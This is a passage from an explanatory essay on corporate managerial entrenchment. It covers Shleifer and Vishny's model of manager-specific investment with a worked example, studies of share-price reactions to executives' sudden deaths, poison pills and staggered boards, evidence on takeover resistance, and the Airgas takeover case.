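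Firms' responses also depended on how much power shareholders had. Exposed firms with weak shareholder rights grew by about 34 percent, while those with strong rights did not grow and raised their payouts to shareholders by almost half. Among exposed firms still in the data five years later, the fastest-growing quarter were 6.8 percentage points less likely to have changed chief executive than the slowest-growing quarter. This difference is weak evidence that growth protected chief executives' jobs, since the chief executive of a growing firm may keep her job simply because the firm is doing well.

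Managers could also have made their firms safer by issuing shares and keeping the cash. Gormley and Matsa found little evidence that they did, and suggest that large cash holdings would have made investors suspicious. They cite research linking such holdings to executive turnover and to proxy fights, in which dissatisfied shareholders campaign to replace directors. A manager worried about her job might therefore prefer to buy a business that produces cash.

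The published abstract says that the growth "appears to be primarily motivated" by managers' personal exposure to risk. The 2010 version said only that this exposure may also have been a motive, which is perhaps closer to what the evidence can support. The data on shareholder rights cover just 18 percent of the firms, mostly large ones. Part of what the buyers' shareholders lost may have gone to the sellers. Akbulut and Matsusaka, in *50+ Years of Diversification Announcements*, studied 4,764 mergers and found that diversifying mergers raised the combined value of buyer and target at least as much as related mergers did. Managers of exposed firms may still have overpaid for acquisitions to protect themselves, but this finding suggests that diversification itself need not destroy value.

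A comparison of countries bears more directly on removal. Gormley and Matsa summarise work by Acharya, Amihud and Litov, who find more diversifying acquisitions and less risky investment in countries where creditors have stronger rights, especially where those rights make managers more likely to lose their jobs when the firm is in distress, as under Swedish bankruptcy law. The comparison can't establish the cause by itself, because countries differ in many other ways, including how easily firms can raise money. But an unrelated difference would be unlikely to vary in step with the rules on removing managers.

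### Other reasons to buy unrelated businesses

The rival explanations make different predictions about which firms diversify, and about what happens when managers own more of the company.

| Explanation | Where diversification should be most common | Effect of a larger managerial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting rents | Firms whose managers may lose unusually good jobs | Less, because managers bear more of the cost |
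| Risk aversion | Firms in danger whose managers have much of their wealth in the firm | More, if the stake is a large part of their wealth |
| Enjoying a larger firm | Firms with weak oversight, whether or not they are in danger | Less |
| Free cash flow | Firms with spare cash and few good projects | Less |
| Overconfidence | Firms whose managers overrate their own abilities | No clear effect |
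| Business reasons | Firms with something useful to offer the target | More, if the purchase raises the firm's value |

Free cash flow is the money left over after a firm has paid for all its worthwhile projects. In a 1986 article, the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers tend to waste it on growth when they should return it to shareholders. One of his main examples was the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies began buying unrelated businesses, from dog food to whisky, soon after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. After a 1981 study documented the harm of second-hand smoke, R.J. Reynolds bought Nabisco and Philip Morris bought General Foods.

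The tobacco example fits Jensen's explanation, since cigarettes brought in far more money than the companies could usefully spend on making them. But it also fits self-protection, because both waves followed news that threatened the companies' future. The carcinogen study makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart, because the firms that grew tended to have low cash flow, high debt and no dividends, and they paid for their growth mainly by issuing shares. They can't have been looking to spend spare cash.

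It matters which explanation is right, because fixing one problem can make the other worse. More debt leaves a manager with less spare cash, since she must use it to pay interest. But Gormley and Matsa point out that debt also makes a firm more vulnerable to a shock, which gives a frightened manager more reason to diversify.

Some managers may like running a larger company for the pay or prestige. This preference could explain why weakly governed firms grew most, but not why a new danger set off the growth or why the growth was concentrated in vulnerable firms. Gormley and Matsa conclude that career concerns describe these managers better than a taste for empire building. The two motives overlap, since a manager who is dismissed also loses the benefits of running a large company.

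Rents and risk aversion are harder to tell apart as motives. The best clue is that exposed firms grew more where senior managers owned a larger share of the company. A larger stake should have led a risk-neutral manager protecting her rents to grow the firm less, because she would have borne more of the cost, so the result suggests risk aversion. However, Gormley and Matsa had ownership data for only 23 percent of the firms and didn't know how much other wealth the managers had. Firms whose managers had large stakes may also have grown more because those managers were harder for other shareholders to stop.

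An overconfident manager buys companies because she overestimates what she can do with them. A manager who fears for the firm might make the same purchases, but we would expect her to sell her shares and cash in her stock options when she can, while an overconfident manager would hold on to hers. Wintoki and Xi (2022), in *Shocks to CEO Overconfidence and the Deflation of Hubris in Acquisitions*, use retained options as a sign of overconfidence. They find that chief executives are less likely to hold such options, and make fewer but better acquisitions, after other chief executives they are connected to are unexpectedly fired.

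If managers made acquisitions mainly to protect their jobs, we might expect them to make more after a colleague is fired. They make fewer, which suggests that overconfidence drives many ordinary acquisitions, although a frightened manager might also avoid a bad purchase because it could get her fired. The study covers acquisitions of all kinds, so the pattern may differ for diversifying ones.

Firms also have good business reasons to diversify. In the 1960s, bidders earned the highest returns when they had plenty of money and bought firms that struggled to raise it, according to *A Re-Examination of the Conglomerate Merger Wave in the 1960s*. In *Why Firms Diversify*, Morck and Yeung (2020) find that diversification adds value at firms with intangible assets from research or advertising, which a firm can use in a new industry without using them up. Diversification destroys value at firms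 without such assets, and they presume, but do not show, that agency problems are the cause. The buyers in the carcinogen study are hard to explain this way, since they looked for targets with cash and low debt.

Reducing risk can itself be a business reason to diversify. *Risk Reduction Through Acquisitions* (2006) argues that if a firm might fail, employees and others who deal with it will hesitate to make investments that are useful only to that firm, such as learning its particular methods. Shareholders can't solve this by diversifying their own portfolios, because their other investments don't make the firm more likely to survive. To that extent, the premise of Amihud and Lev's puzzle is too strong, and a manager who makes her own job safer may sometimes benefit her shareholders too.

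## How do managers make themselves costly to replace?

A manager can protect her job by arranging the company so that it would earn less without her. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager who can do this with the shareholders' money invests well past the point at which they would want her to stop, and she can destroy far more value than she gains.

### The model

The manager decides how much of the firm's money to put into a business that she runs well, for example by building a specialised plant. Before her pay, the firm is then worth

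value under the manager = a₁ × B(I) − p × I,

where *I* is the investment, *p* is the cost of each unit, *a₁* is her ability in this business and *B(I)* is the profit per unit of ability. Each further unit of investment adds to profit, but adds less than the one before. If the board replaces her, her successor inherits the plant and can add a further investment *J*:

value under the replacement = a₂ × B(I + J) − p × (I + J).

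Shleifer and Vishny assume that this investment is irreversible and manager-specific. Irreversible means that *J* cannot be negative, so the successor cannot sell the plant to get the money back. They set the resale price at zero for simplicity, but a heavy loss on resale would have a similar effect. Hiring extra workers would not protect the manager, because a successor could fire them. Manager-specific means that *a₁* is larger than *a₂*. She only has to be better at running this business than anyone the board is likely to hire.

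A less able successor would have wanted a smaller plant, so she adds nothing to the existing one and *J* is zero. The plant then costs the same under either manager, so the gap in profit between them is (a₁ − a₂) × B(I), which widens as the investment grows.

The manager negotiates her pay after she has spent the company's money on the plant. By then the board cannot recover the cost, so a sensible board ignores it and considers only which manager would earn more from the plant. The board may have approved the spending because it trusted her strategy or knew too little to object. Shleifer and Vishny point out that even several years after an acquisition, directors would struggle to tell whether the manager had paid 10 percent too much.

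A manager's pay rises with the gap between what she earns for the company and what her replacement would, though by less than the full amount. Pay includes perquisites and any pet projects that the board knowingly tolerates. A lenient board dismisses her only when the replacement would earn the company more than she does by over some amount *C*. For a vigilant board, *C* is close to zero. Shleifer and Vishny think *C* is high at many companies, and that managers can raise it by influencing who joins the board.

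### A worked example

Let B(I) be 2√I, let each unit of investment cost 1, and let *C* be zero. The manager's ability is 1.2 and the replacement's is 1.0. The manager owns 5 percent of the shares and receives 30 percent of the gap as pay.

| | Investment that maximises firm value | Investment the manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 1.44 | 5.48 |
| Profit under the manager, before the cost of the investment | 2.88 | 5.62 |
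| Profit under the replacement, before the same cost | 2.40 | 4.68 |
| Gap | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Manager's pay | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Firm value before her pay | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| Firm value after her pay | 1.30 | −0.14 |

The manager chooses the investment at which one more unit would no longer make her richer. If θ is her shareholding, *s* is her share of the gap and B′(I) is the profit per unit of ability from one more unit of investment, this happens when

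θ × (a₁ × B′(I) − p) + (1 − θ) × s × (a₁ − a₂) × B′(I) = 0.

The first term is the effect on her shares, and the second is the effect on her pay, minus the part she bears as a shareholder. At an investment of 1.44, the first term is zero and the second is positive, so she keeps investing. At 5.48, the last dollar invested brings in only 51 cents. Her 5 percent of the 49-cent loss costs her about 2.4 cents, but her pay rises by about the same amount, so she stops.

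The manager's extra investment destroyed 1.30 of firm value. It raised her pay by 0.14 but reduced the value of her shares by 0.07, so her net gain was 0.065, about a twentieth of the value destroyed. Shleifer and Vishny therefore argue that low executive pay relative to company value does not prove that entrenchment is cheap for shareholders.

Both of the board's options are now poor. Keeping the manager gives shareholders 5.34 after her pay, and replacing her gives them 4.68 before the successor's pay. If the board had hired the less able manager at the start, that manager would have invested 1.00 and the firm would have been worth 1.00, much more than the 0.14 it is worth now. The board can't recover that value because the investment is irreversible. If the firm could resell the plant at cost, a successor could shrink it to her preferred size and restore a value of 1.00, and the expansion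 would have made the current manager easier to replace.

The example has no uncertainty, so risk aversion plays no part in it. At the value-maximising investment, the board already prefers the manager, so she is in no danger of dismissal and invests more only to increase her rents. In practice she can't be sure whom the board might find, so a wider gap also makes her job safer. A ruin-avoiding agent would keep investing past 5.48 for as long as each further unit made removal less likely.

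### How much waste to expect

The amount of waste depends heavily on the manager's share of the gap, and economists disagree about its size. Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, estimate that chief executives keep about 65 percent of the marginal rent from their relationship with the firm, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 52 to 85 percent. They also cite much lower estimates from models that match executives to firms. Executives keep about 20 percent of the value they add in Terviö's model and 2 percent in Gabaix and Landier's. These studies don't all measure quite the same thing, but each figure can serve as a rough value for *s*.

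| Manager's share of the gap | Investment she chooses | Firm value before her pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 3.84 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 5.48 | 0.14 |
| 65% | 13.47 | −4.66 |

*All other numbers are as in the worked example.*

The problem almost disappears at the lowest estimate, but at the highest the manager would invest far more than the firm could ever earn back, and no board would allow that. A smaller shareholding has the same effect as a larger share of the gap. A manager with a more typical 1 percent of the shares would choose an investment of about 51. Shleifer and Vishny accept that the board or a hostile buyer would step in well before this. The model is therefore better at explaining which way a manager will push than how far she will get, which depends on limits outside the equations. These could include a cap on the capital she may spend, or a promise of severance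 pay that gives her less reason to entrench herself.

### Promises, growth and acquisitions

A plant manager can make himself hard to replace by always being in the middle of a project that only he can finish. Chief executives have more options, including making promises. An explicit contract binds the company even after the manager leaves, but an implicit contract is an unwritten understanding that rests on trust, often in the manager personally. For example, she might keep a valuable designer on modest pay by letting him expect a promotion later. If he doubts that a successor would honour this, he may leave when she does. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers therefore leave too many promises unwritten, even when writing them down would cost nothing. Their example is Steve Ross, the chief executive of Warner and one of the highest-paid in the United States, whose friend, the film director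 Steven Spielberg, threatened to stop making films with Warner if Ross left.

Some written contracts, such as a loan that falls due if the management changes, also entrench a manager. Shleifer and Vishny worry less about these contracts because the board can see what it is approving, and they treat them as part of the manager's pay.

A manager becomes more costly to replace when the firm grows in her own field, because her advantage over a replacement then applies to a larger business. Suppose a railroad has more cash than it needs, and shareholders would do best if it paid the money out as dividends. A chief executive who is the best available person to run a railroad will upgrade the track instead, because that makes more of the firm's value depend on her skill. In fields where she is weak, the same motive may lead her to keep the firm smaller than it should be.

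A manager has a reason to move the firm into a new business if others could run its main business better than she can. For example, a company that loses its technological lead may need a cost-cutter more than the marketing expert who runs it. The marketing expert can respond by buying a firm with established brands, and will overpay if necessary. Almost any unrelated business would do if she only wanted to make the firm steadier, but to make herself harder to replace she needs one that suits her skills.

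A manager also benefits from selling divisions that others could run better, because those divisions make her look replaceable. Shleifer and Vishny expect such sales to raise the seller's share price almost every time. Buyers who can run a division better will bid more than it is worth under her management, so she rarely has to accept a low price. When she is the buyer, there is no similar safeguard against paying too much.

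A manager can also make herself costly to replace by making the alternative worse. In the model in *Synergies and Internal Agency Conflicts* (Fulghieri and Hodrick, 2006), a division head who fears her division will be sold can lower its value to an outside buyer. Suppose the division is worth 10 where it is and 12 to a buyer, and she can reduce the buyer's value to 11. If the division is a separate firm, the directors will sell it even at 11, so she has no reason to reduce its value and shareholders get 12. But if it first merges with another business and the merger adds 1.5, keeping the division is worth 11.5, and she can prevent the sale by reducing the buyer's value to 11. Shareholders then get 11.5 instead of 12, so the merger leaves them worse off despite its real benefits.

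### What happens to share prices when an executive dies

It is hard to measure how much a company depends on its chief executive, because boards usually replace executives when other things are changing too. A sudden death is different because nobody chose the timing. The change in the share price afterwards shows what investors think the executive was worth to shareholders compared with her likely successor, after allowing for pay and the cost of the transition. If boards always had the best available person at fair pay, a death could never raise the share price.

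*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) examines 53 deaths. The average effect on share prices was small, but returns varied more than usual around the announcements, as they would if some deaths hurt shareholders and others helped them. The reactions were related to whether the executive had founded the company and to the cost of renegotiating or ending the employment agreement. According to Nguyen and Nielsen, share prices in that study rose after the deaths of founders and fell after the deaths of professional chief executives.

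Salas (2010), in *Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths*, tried to identify the executives whom boards were most likely to have kept too long. Age and tenure were each only weakly related to how share prices reacted to an executive's sudden death. But prices rose by 6.8 percent when the executive had served more than ten years and the shares had done worse than expected over the previous three years.

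*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) is the largest of these studies to examine in detail how share-price reactions differ between chief executives. It covers 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at American public companies between 1980 and 2012, excluding suicides because a company's troubles might have caused them. Over four trading days around the announcement, the market-adjusted return averaged −1.02 percent, which is not statistically different from zero. But the shares fell by at least 13 percent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 percent in another tenth. The corresponding figures for an ordinary four-day period shortly before were about 6 percent in each direction.

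Share prices rose by 4.4 percent on average when the chief executive was over 65 and fell by 3.4 percent when the chief executive was under 59. The difference was wider among founders, with a rise of 7.0 percent for the older group and a fall of 5.9 percent for the younger. Age alone does not seem to be the reason. After Jenter and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, prices rose by 3.7 percent for older chief executives with long tenure and fell by 0.5 percent for those with short tenure. The researchers suggest that many older chief executives reduce the value of their firms, and that only those who are entrenched can stay on while doing so.

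These investors were probably not just reacting to a dramatic event. Relative to similar companies, profitability later improved at the firms whose shares had reacted best and worsened at those whose shares had reacted worst. Over the next three years, the firms with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than the comparison firms, while those with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

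It is less clear whether the results show that these executives entrenched themselves through manager-specific investment. In the worked example, if the manager died after building the plant, the value to shareholders would drop from 5.34 to 4.68, and the share price would fall by about 12 percent. The price would rise only if she died before spending the money. So a large fall after a death could mean that the executive was very good or that she had made the firm depend on her, and we can't tell which from the share price. The falls were largest at small and newly listed firms, where talent seems the more likely explanation. The rises after the deaths of long-serving executives seem better explained by a lenient board, the *C* in the model.

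Shleifer and Vishny have another explanation, based on implicit contracts, for the rises in share price after managers' deaths. Suppose customers loyal to the manager bring in 10 a year and she takes 8, leaving 2 for shareholders. If the board fires her, the customers go with her and shareholders lose their 2. If she dies, the customers can't follow her to another firm, so some may stay. If half stay, shareholders have 5, less her successor's pay. A death can therefore raise the share price even when firing her would have been a mistake, so a rise does not prove that the board was wrong to keep her.

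This explanation requires large savings on pay, and Jenter and colleagues find little sign of them. In the 48 cases where they could compare pay, successors earned a median of 7 percent more than the executives who had died. The annual changes in pay averaged only 0.05 percent of company value. These figures would not include perks or tolerated pet projects, but better management seems a more likely source of most of the gains.

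Cases of illness give some further evidence that executives stay too long. Jenter and colleagues identified 80 chief executives whose illness became public before they died or left. Share prices did not change significantly when the illness became known, but rose by 2.05 percent on average around the announcement of their departure. Investors may have been relieved that an ailing executive was gone, or just that the uncertainty was over.

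Age, tenure, founder status and the features of the firm together explain less than 35 percent of the variation in reactions, so this evidence does not show that entrenchment is the main reason they differ. Most of the companies were small: the median firm had assets of $92 million in the full set of 449 deaths, which includes those that followed an illness.

### What successors sell

If a manager has been holding on to businesses for her own benefit, her successor should be quicker to get rid of them. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, found that companies were more likely to sell bad recent acquisitions when management changed. He counted an acquisition as bad if the company sold it at a loss or the press considered it unprofitable. The increase was about the same whether the chief executive had resigned or had apparently retired at 65. The retirements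 matter because a board that forces out a chief executive over a failed acquisition would probably sell the acquisition too, whereas retirements at 65 are rarely timed to suit a sale.

The study was small, with only ten of its deals ending in a sale after a change of chief executive, according to Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013). Their own working paper, *CEO Investment Cycles*, follows 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 American firms between 1980 and 2009, and finds the same pattern. The extra sales and closures in a new chief executive's first three years came from businesses that the predecessor had set up and that ranked in the bottom tenth for operating performance. New chief executives were less likely to drop such businesses if they had been part of the old management themselves, or if it still had a strong presence on the board.

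Investment then rises again. As a share of existing capital, it was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in a chief executive's first three years than later in the same person's tenure, against a median of 24 percent. The stock market's response to the firm's acquisitions worsened over time and eventually turned negative, which suggests that the increase wasn't just due to better opportunities. Pan and colleagues attribute it to the chief executive's growing control of the board, measured by the share of directors appointed during the executive's tenure. To check that the control came first, they used board changes caused by directors' retirements.

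The cycle also appeared when the previous chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired, so it doesn't only follow firings for poor results. *Corporate capital budgeting and CEO turnover* (Hornstein, 2013) likewise finds that many firms invest too much before a change of chief executive and stop investing around the time it happens.

These findings fit a lenient board better than they fit manager-specific investment. Shleifer and Vishny's strictest assumption is that a successor could not sell the old investments for anything, yet successors did sell some of them. If the investments were manager-specific, a successor whose skills differed from her predecessor's should also have changed more, but Pan and colleagues found cycles of similar size whether or not the new chief executive's skills were likely to suit the firm's existing businesses. Weisbach concluded only that his results were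 consistent with several theories of the agency problem, including the theory that managers hate to admit their own mistakes, while their successors have no trouble admitting them.

### Managers who simply like their projects

The railroad chief executive may upgrade the track because she loves railroads. Shleifer and Vishny concede that this explanation would be "extremely difficult" to disprove, since a theory that managers do what they enjoy fits anything we see them do. They reply that a chief executive doesn't get the freedom to do what she likes just by holding the post. She has to acquire it, and one way is to make herself valuable to shareholders.

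The two theories differ in ways a researcher could test. If better railroad managers become available, a manager who loves railroads should keep investing in them, while one who wants to be irreplaceable should start buying something else. The enthusiast also has no reason to prefer a plant she could never resell over one she could, or an unwritten promise over a written one. The studies of deaths and divestments don't test these differences. They show that some executives stay after shareholders would be better off without them, and that successors undo some of what they built, but the evidence would look much the same if those executives were only enjoying themselves under a tolerant board.

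## When do managers fight a takeover?

Managers are more likely to fight a takeover when they would personally lose from it, and more likely to agree to sell when they are about to retire. But a board may also refuse a bid to get a better price, and from outside this looks much like self-protection, because boards can use the same defences for either purpose.

### How a poison pill works

A manager who has made herself costly to replace has less to fear from her own board, but a hostile buyer can bypass the board and go straight to the shareholders. A poison pill, formally a shareholder rights plan, is designed to stop this. Once anyone acquires more than a set stake, often 10 to 20 percent, it gives every other shareholder the right to buy new shares at a discount.

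Suppose a company has 1,000 shares worth $10 each, and a buyer acquires 200 of them for $2,000. The company's poison pill then lets the other shareholders buy one new share at $5 for each share they hold. If they all do so, the company takes in $4,000 and is worth $14,000, divided among 1,800 shares, or $7.78 each. The buyer's stake shrinks from 20 percent to 11 percent and loses $444 in value, which the other shareholders gain. If they instead bought four new shares at $5 for each one they held, the buyer would lose 38 percent of its money and end up with less than 5 percent of the company.

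Buyers almost never trigger a pill on purpose. The board can cancel the rights for a trivial sum, so a hostile buyer usually makes its offer conditional on the board doing so. The offer then depends on the directors the buyer wanted to bypass. A board can usually adopt a pill without asking the shareholders, even after a bid has arrived.

### Why a staggered board makes the pill stronger

The buyer can still try to replace the directors. If they all stand for election every year, it can put up its own candidates, win the vote and have them cancel the pill. On a staggered board, also called a classified board, only some directors, usually a third, stand each year. A buyer that wins every available seat on a board of nine has three votes, and must win again a year later to have six.

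Each defence is much weaker alone. A pill may last only until the next annual meeting if the board isn't staggered. Without a pill, a staggered board cannot stop shareholders from selling, and a buyer who owns most of the company can wait for the directors' terms to end. With both in place, the buyer can't buy the shares or quickly replace the directors who are blocking it. Thomas Bates, a finance professor at Arizona State University, describes staggered boards in W. P. Carey School's *Takeover attempts* (2017) as having "almost impenetrable takeover defenses". But he found that companies with such boards are just as likely as others to complete a sale, and more likely to receive a higher second bid.

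### What Delaware courts ask of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide how far a board may go in resisting a takeover. The courts normally leave business decisions to the directors and presume that they acted in good faith. But directors who fight a bid may be protecting their own jobs, so in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985) the Delaware Supreme Court required them to justify their defences before they get the benefit of that presumption. They must show that they had reasonable grounds, after a proper investigation, for thinking the bid threatened the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to the threat.

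A bid can count as a threat because its price is too low. This makes the test weak at detecting self-protection, since a board that wants to keep its seats can often find a respectable valuation above the bid. Directors with mixed motives can probably pass if their grounds are good.

British directors have much less freedom to fight a takeover. According to *Self-Serving Fiduciaries?* (Carline, Gogineni and Yadav, 2022), the United Kingdom and 19 European Union countries limit, with varying strictness, any board action that could frustrate a bid unless shareholders approve it.

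### What a chief executive loses when her company is sold

Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack (2002), in *What's In It For Me?*, followed the chief executives of 311 American companies whose sale was announced between 1995 and 1997. Just over half became officers of the buyer, but many did not stay long. About two-thirds of all the executives had left by the buyer's first annual filing after the deal, and 36 percent of the rest left within two years. Only about a sixth eventually found an executive post at another firm. In seven deals, the companies agreed on when the top job would change hands, but only one handover happened as planned.

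However, the median executive gained about $4 to $5 million from the sale, or six to nine times a year's salary and bonus. Some of this came from shares and options, which rose in value because the buyer paid all shareholders a premium. The rest came from payments that only the executive received, including golden parachutes.

These stakes can set a manager against her shareholders. Suppose a buyer offers a 30 percent premium for a company worth $400 million. The chief executive owns 1 percent of the shares, earns $520,000 a year and would get no payment for leaving. She plans to retire at 65 and doesn't expect to find another job. These numbers are close to the medians in the study by Hartzell and colleagues.

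| | Aged 55 | Aged 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on her shares | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Pay she gives up before retirement | $5.2 million | $1.04 million |
| Net effect on her | −$4.0 million | +$0.16 million |
| Gain to all shareholders | $120 million | $120 million |

*Future pay is not discounted.*

The manager would accept a bid worth $120 million to the shareholders if she were 63, but at 55 she would refuse it. At that age, the premium would have to reach 130 percent before her shares made up for her lost pay.

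### Do these stakes predict resistance?

Walkling and Long (1984) ran the first direct test in *Agency Theory, Managerial Welfare, and Takeover Bid Resistance*, using cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. They found that whether managers resisted was related to how the bid would change their personal wealth. Cotter and Zenner (1994) found the same pattern in *How Managerial Wealth Affects the Tender Offer Process*. The more managers stood to gain, the less likely they were to resist and the more likely the offer was to succeed.

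These results are consistent with managers protecting themselves, but some of the correlation could arise without any conflict of interest. A manager who owns shares gains less from a low bid, and an honest manager would also refuse more low bids. A better test would use something that changes how much the manager loses in a takeover but is unrelated to the quality of the bid.

Jenter and Lewellen (2015), in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, used chief executives' age as a proxy for how much they would lose by selling the company. Many people retire at 65, so a chief executive close to that age gives up little. In data on American public companies from 1989 to 2007, the chance of a successful takeover bid was about 4.4 percent a year for chief executives just below retirement age and 5.8 percent for those aged 64 to 66. The increase was abrupt, so it is hard to attribute to a gradual effect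 of ageing. Clout, Ghannam and colleagues (2021) later replicated the result in *Eyes on the prize*.

Younger executives do not appear to have been refusing bids to get better prices, since their shareholders did not receive higher premiums when a sale went through. Premiums were slightly higher at the companies with retirement-age executives, though the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of retirement age was also much smaller at well-governed companies. A one-standard-deviation improvement in Jenter and Lewellen's governance index reduced this effect from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7, which suggests that stronger boards had already been making younger executives consider good offers.

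Jenter and Lewellen also tested other explanations. They found no sign that retirement-age executives were selling the company to cash in their own shares, or that the effect was larger where a successor would be hard to find. Buyers who wanted to replace bad management were also no more likely to target these executives. However, the study counts sales and bids rather than refusals. Buyers may approach older executives more often because they expect a friendlier answer. In that case, a younger executive's reluctance would still prevent sales, without her having to refuse a bid.

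Executives near retirement give up their posts more easily. This looks like a response to rents, since an executive with two years left has less to lose than one with ten. An agent trying to avoid ruin would have resisted as firmly at 63 as at 55.

The deals executives negotiate also suggest that they put a price on their posts. Hartzell and colleagues estimate that executives who did not become officers of the buyer negotiated about $4.7 million more in special cash payments than those who did. Executives who had been paid more than others in similar posts also received larger payments, of about three to four times the yearly excess. Shareholders may have paid for some of this, since they received lower premiums in deals where the chief executive got a special bonus or a post with the buyer. But fewer than 3 percent of the deals in the study began with an unsolicited bid, and because it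 covers only completed deals, it leaves out executives who would have refused at any price.

### When a refusal is a way of bargaining

A board that refuses a bid may want a higher price or time to find another buyer. In Schwert (2000), *Hostility in Takeovers*, most deals that the press described as hostile could not be distinguished from friendly ones in economic terms. The main difference was that the public learned about the negotiations earlier. A hostile bid therefore does not always mean that managers are defending their jobs.

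Bates and Becher (2017), in *Bid Resistance by Takeover Targets*, tried to distinguish bargaining from self-protection by estimating a reasonable offer for each company. A board that is bargaining should refuse low bids and accept high ones, whereas a board protecting itself should refuse both. They found that boards were more likely to refuse low bids, and that low first bids were more often followed by higher ones. Chief executives who failed to complete a sale at a good price were often forced out.

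Yahoo is a well-known example of a company that was wrong to refuse a takeover bid. In 2008 Microsoft offered more than 60 percent above Yahoo's share price, and the chief executive, Jerry Yang, rejected both that offer and a higher one. The share price fell, and Yang lost his post within months. Refusing a bid therefore does not always save a manager's job, but a manager who would almost certainly lose it in a sale may still prefer to risk being dismissed by the board.

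A buyer who expects a stubborn board may never bid, so a study of bids will miss some of the most entrenched managers. Jenter and Lewellen's study is more likely to detect them because it also includes companies that received no bid. Their figures imply that if chief executives just below retirement age had sold as readily as those who had reached it, about 14 more of every 1,000 companies they ran would have been acquired each year.

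Carline and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Bates and Becher. They studied 995 American companies that received bids between 1993 and 2012, of which 17.4 percent resisted. They argue that an honest board with strong defences can get a good price without much further resistance, so if boards are honest, companies with more defences should resist less. To exclude defences that a company had adopted because it expected a bid, they relied on differences in defences associated with where companies were based and when they went public. They found that each additional defence raised the chance of resistance by 4.3 percentage points.

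The size of the premium, by contrast, had no detectable effect on resistance. Because a buyer may offer more when it expects a fight, Carline and colleagues made use of buyers' tendency to base their offers on the target's highest share price in the past year. If directors were bargaining, a higher offer should have made them less likely to resist. It did not, so the researchers concluded that the dominant motive was entrenchment.

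Neither result seems strong enough to settle the question. Even an honest board may resist more when it has strong defences, because its refusal carries more weight. The six defences usually considered most powerful had no significant effect. As for premiums, directors may themselves regard last year's highest price as fair. If so, when the share price has fallen a long way, buyers will offer a larger premium but directors will be more reluctant to sell, and these effects could cancel out.

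Asking which boards resist for bad reasons may be more useful than looking for one motive that explains all resistance. An earlier working paper co-written by Yadav separates "harmful" resistance, which observers did not think served shareholders, from other resistance. Harmful resistance was more common where managers' age or shareholdings gave them stronger reasons to keep control, and where boards were less independent. This fits Jenter and Lewellen's finding that the effect of retirement age is weaker at well-governed companies.

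### Air Products and Airgas

In early 2010 Air Products and Chemicals, an American industrial gas company, made a hostile bid for its rival Airgas. Air Products first offered $60 a share in cash and eventually raised this to $70, according to JD Supra. Airgas had both a poison pill and a staggered board, and its directors refused every offer as too low.

Air Products then tried to change the board. It won three seats, the most it could win at one annual meeting. But after the new directors joined, the board still unanimously rejected the $70 offer. Air Products had chosen these three directors, and they had no obvious reason to protect Airgas's managers. They could also see the company's internal plans and forecasts.

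Air Products asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to make Airgas's board cancel the pill. According to Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*, the evidence by then showed that most shareholders were willing to sell, whether or not the price was adequate. If the pill stayed, Air Products could either seek the 67 percent vote needed to remove the whole board at a special meeting or wait eight months for the next group of directors to stand for election.

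In February 2011 the court ruled for Airgas. It found that the board had reasonably believed the offer was too low and that keeping the pill was a reasonable response. As Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011) puts it, the power to defeat an inadequate offer "ultimately lies with" the board, not the shareholders. The judge, Chancellor William Chandler, emphasised that the board was independent and had relied on three outside financial advisers. According to Hamilton (2011), he was not endorsing a right to "just say never". RLF's *Air Products & Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* (2011) reports that he described himself as constrained by earlier Delaware Supreme Court decisions.

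Air Products gave up its bid for Airgas. In November 2015 the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share, slightly more than twice the offer the board had refused.

Defenders of board power can point to that price and to the three new directors, whose judgement is perhaps better evidence because they made it before anyone knew the outcome. Airgas's own lawyers wrote in The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Court Reaffirms the Poison Pill* (2011) that the decision showed how a steadfast board with confidence in its long-term plan can block opportunistic bids. The board's refusals had also already helped raise the offer by $10 a share.

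Critics can reply that the owners wanted to sell and the directors stopped them. Shareholders who needed their money in 2011 had to accept the market price and gained nothing from the later sale. Those who held on waited almost five years for the $143. The S&P 500 rose by a little over half in that time, so $70 invested in the index would have grown to about $108 before dividends. Holding on still earned more than that, but the advantage was much smaller than the difference between $70 and $143. One good outcome also doesn't show that boards usually know better than shareholders, since Yahoo's shareholders had the opposite experience.

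Airgas is weak evidence about entrenchment in either direction. The board's conduct fits honest bargaining well, especially given the three new directors. But the ruling would also protect a board that cared mostly about keeping its seats, as long as it had independent members and advisers willing to say the price was too low.

Hugo Boss's directors had less success in 2026, when Frasers Group became the majority shareholder despite their opposition. The executives may have had less to fear from Frasers than from an unknown buyer, because Frasers was already the largest shareholder when it made the offer. But they stood to lose the protection of the other shareholders, who can no longer outvote Frasers if it wants new management.

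## What do managers do once they are harder to remove?

When American states made hostile takeovers harder in the 1980s, managers of the protected companies seem to have used their new freedom mainly to avoid trouble. Economists found that these managers paid workers more, closed fewer old plants, opened fewer new ones and made their firms less risky. It is less certain that the laws caused these changes, because many boards could already block a hostile buyer with a poison pill.

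### A natural experiment

Comparing companies with and without strong takeover defences could easily mislead. A board may adopt a poison pill because it expects bad results, which would then look like an effect of the pill.

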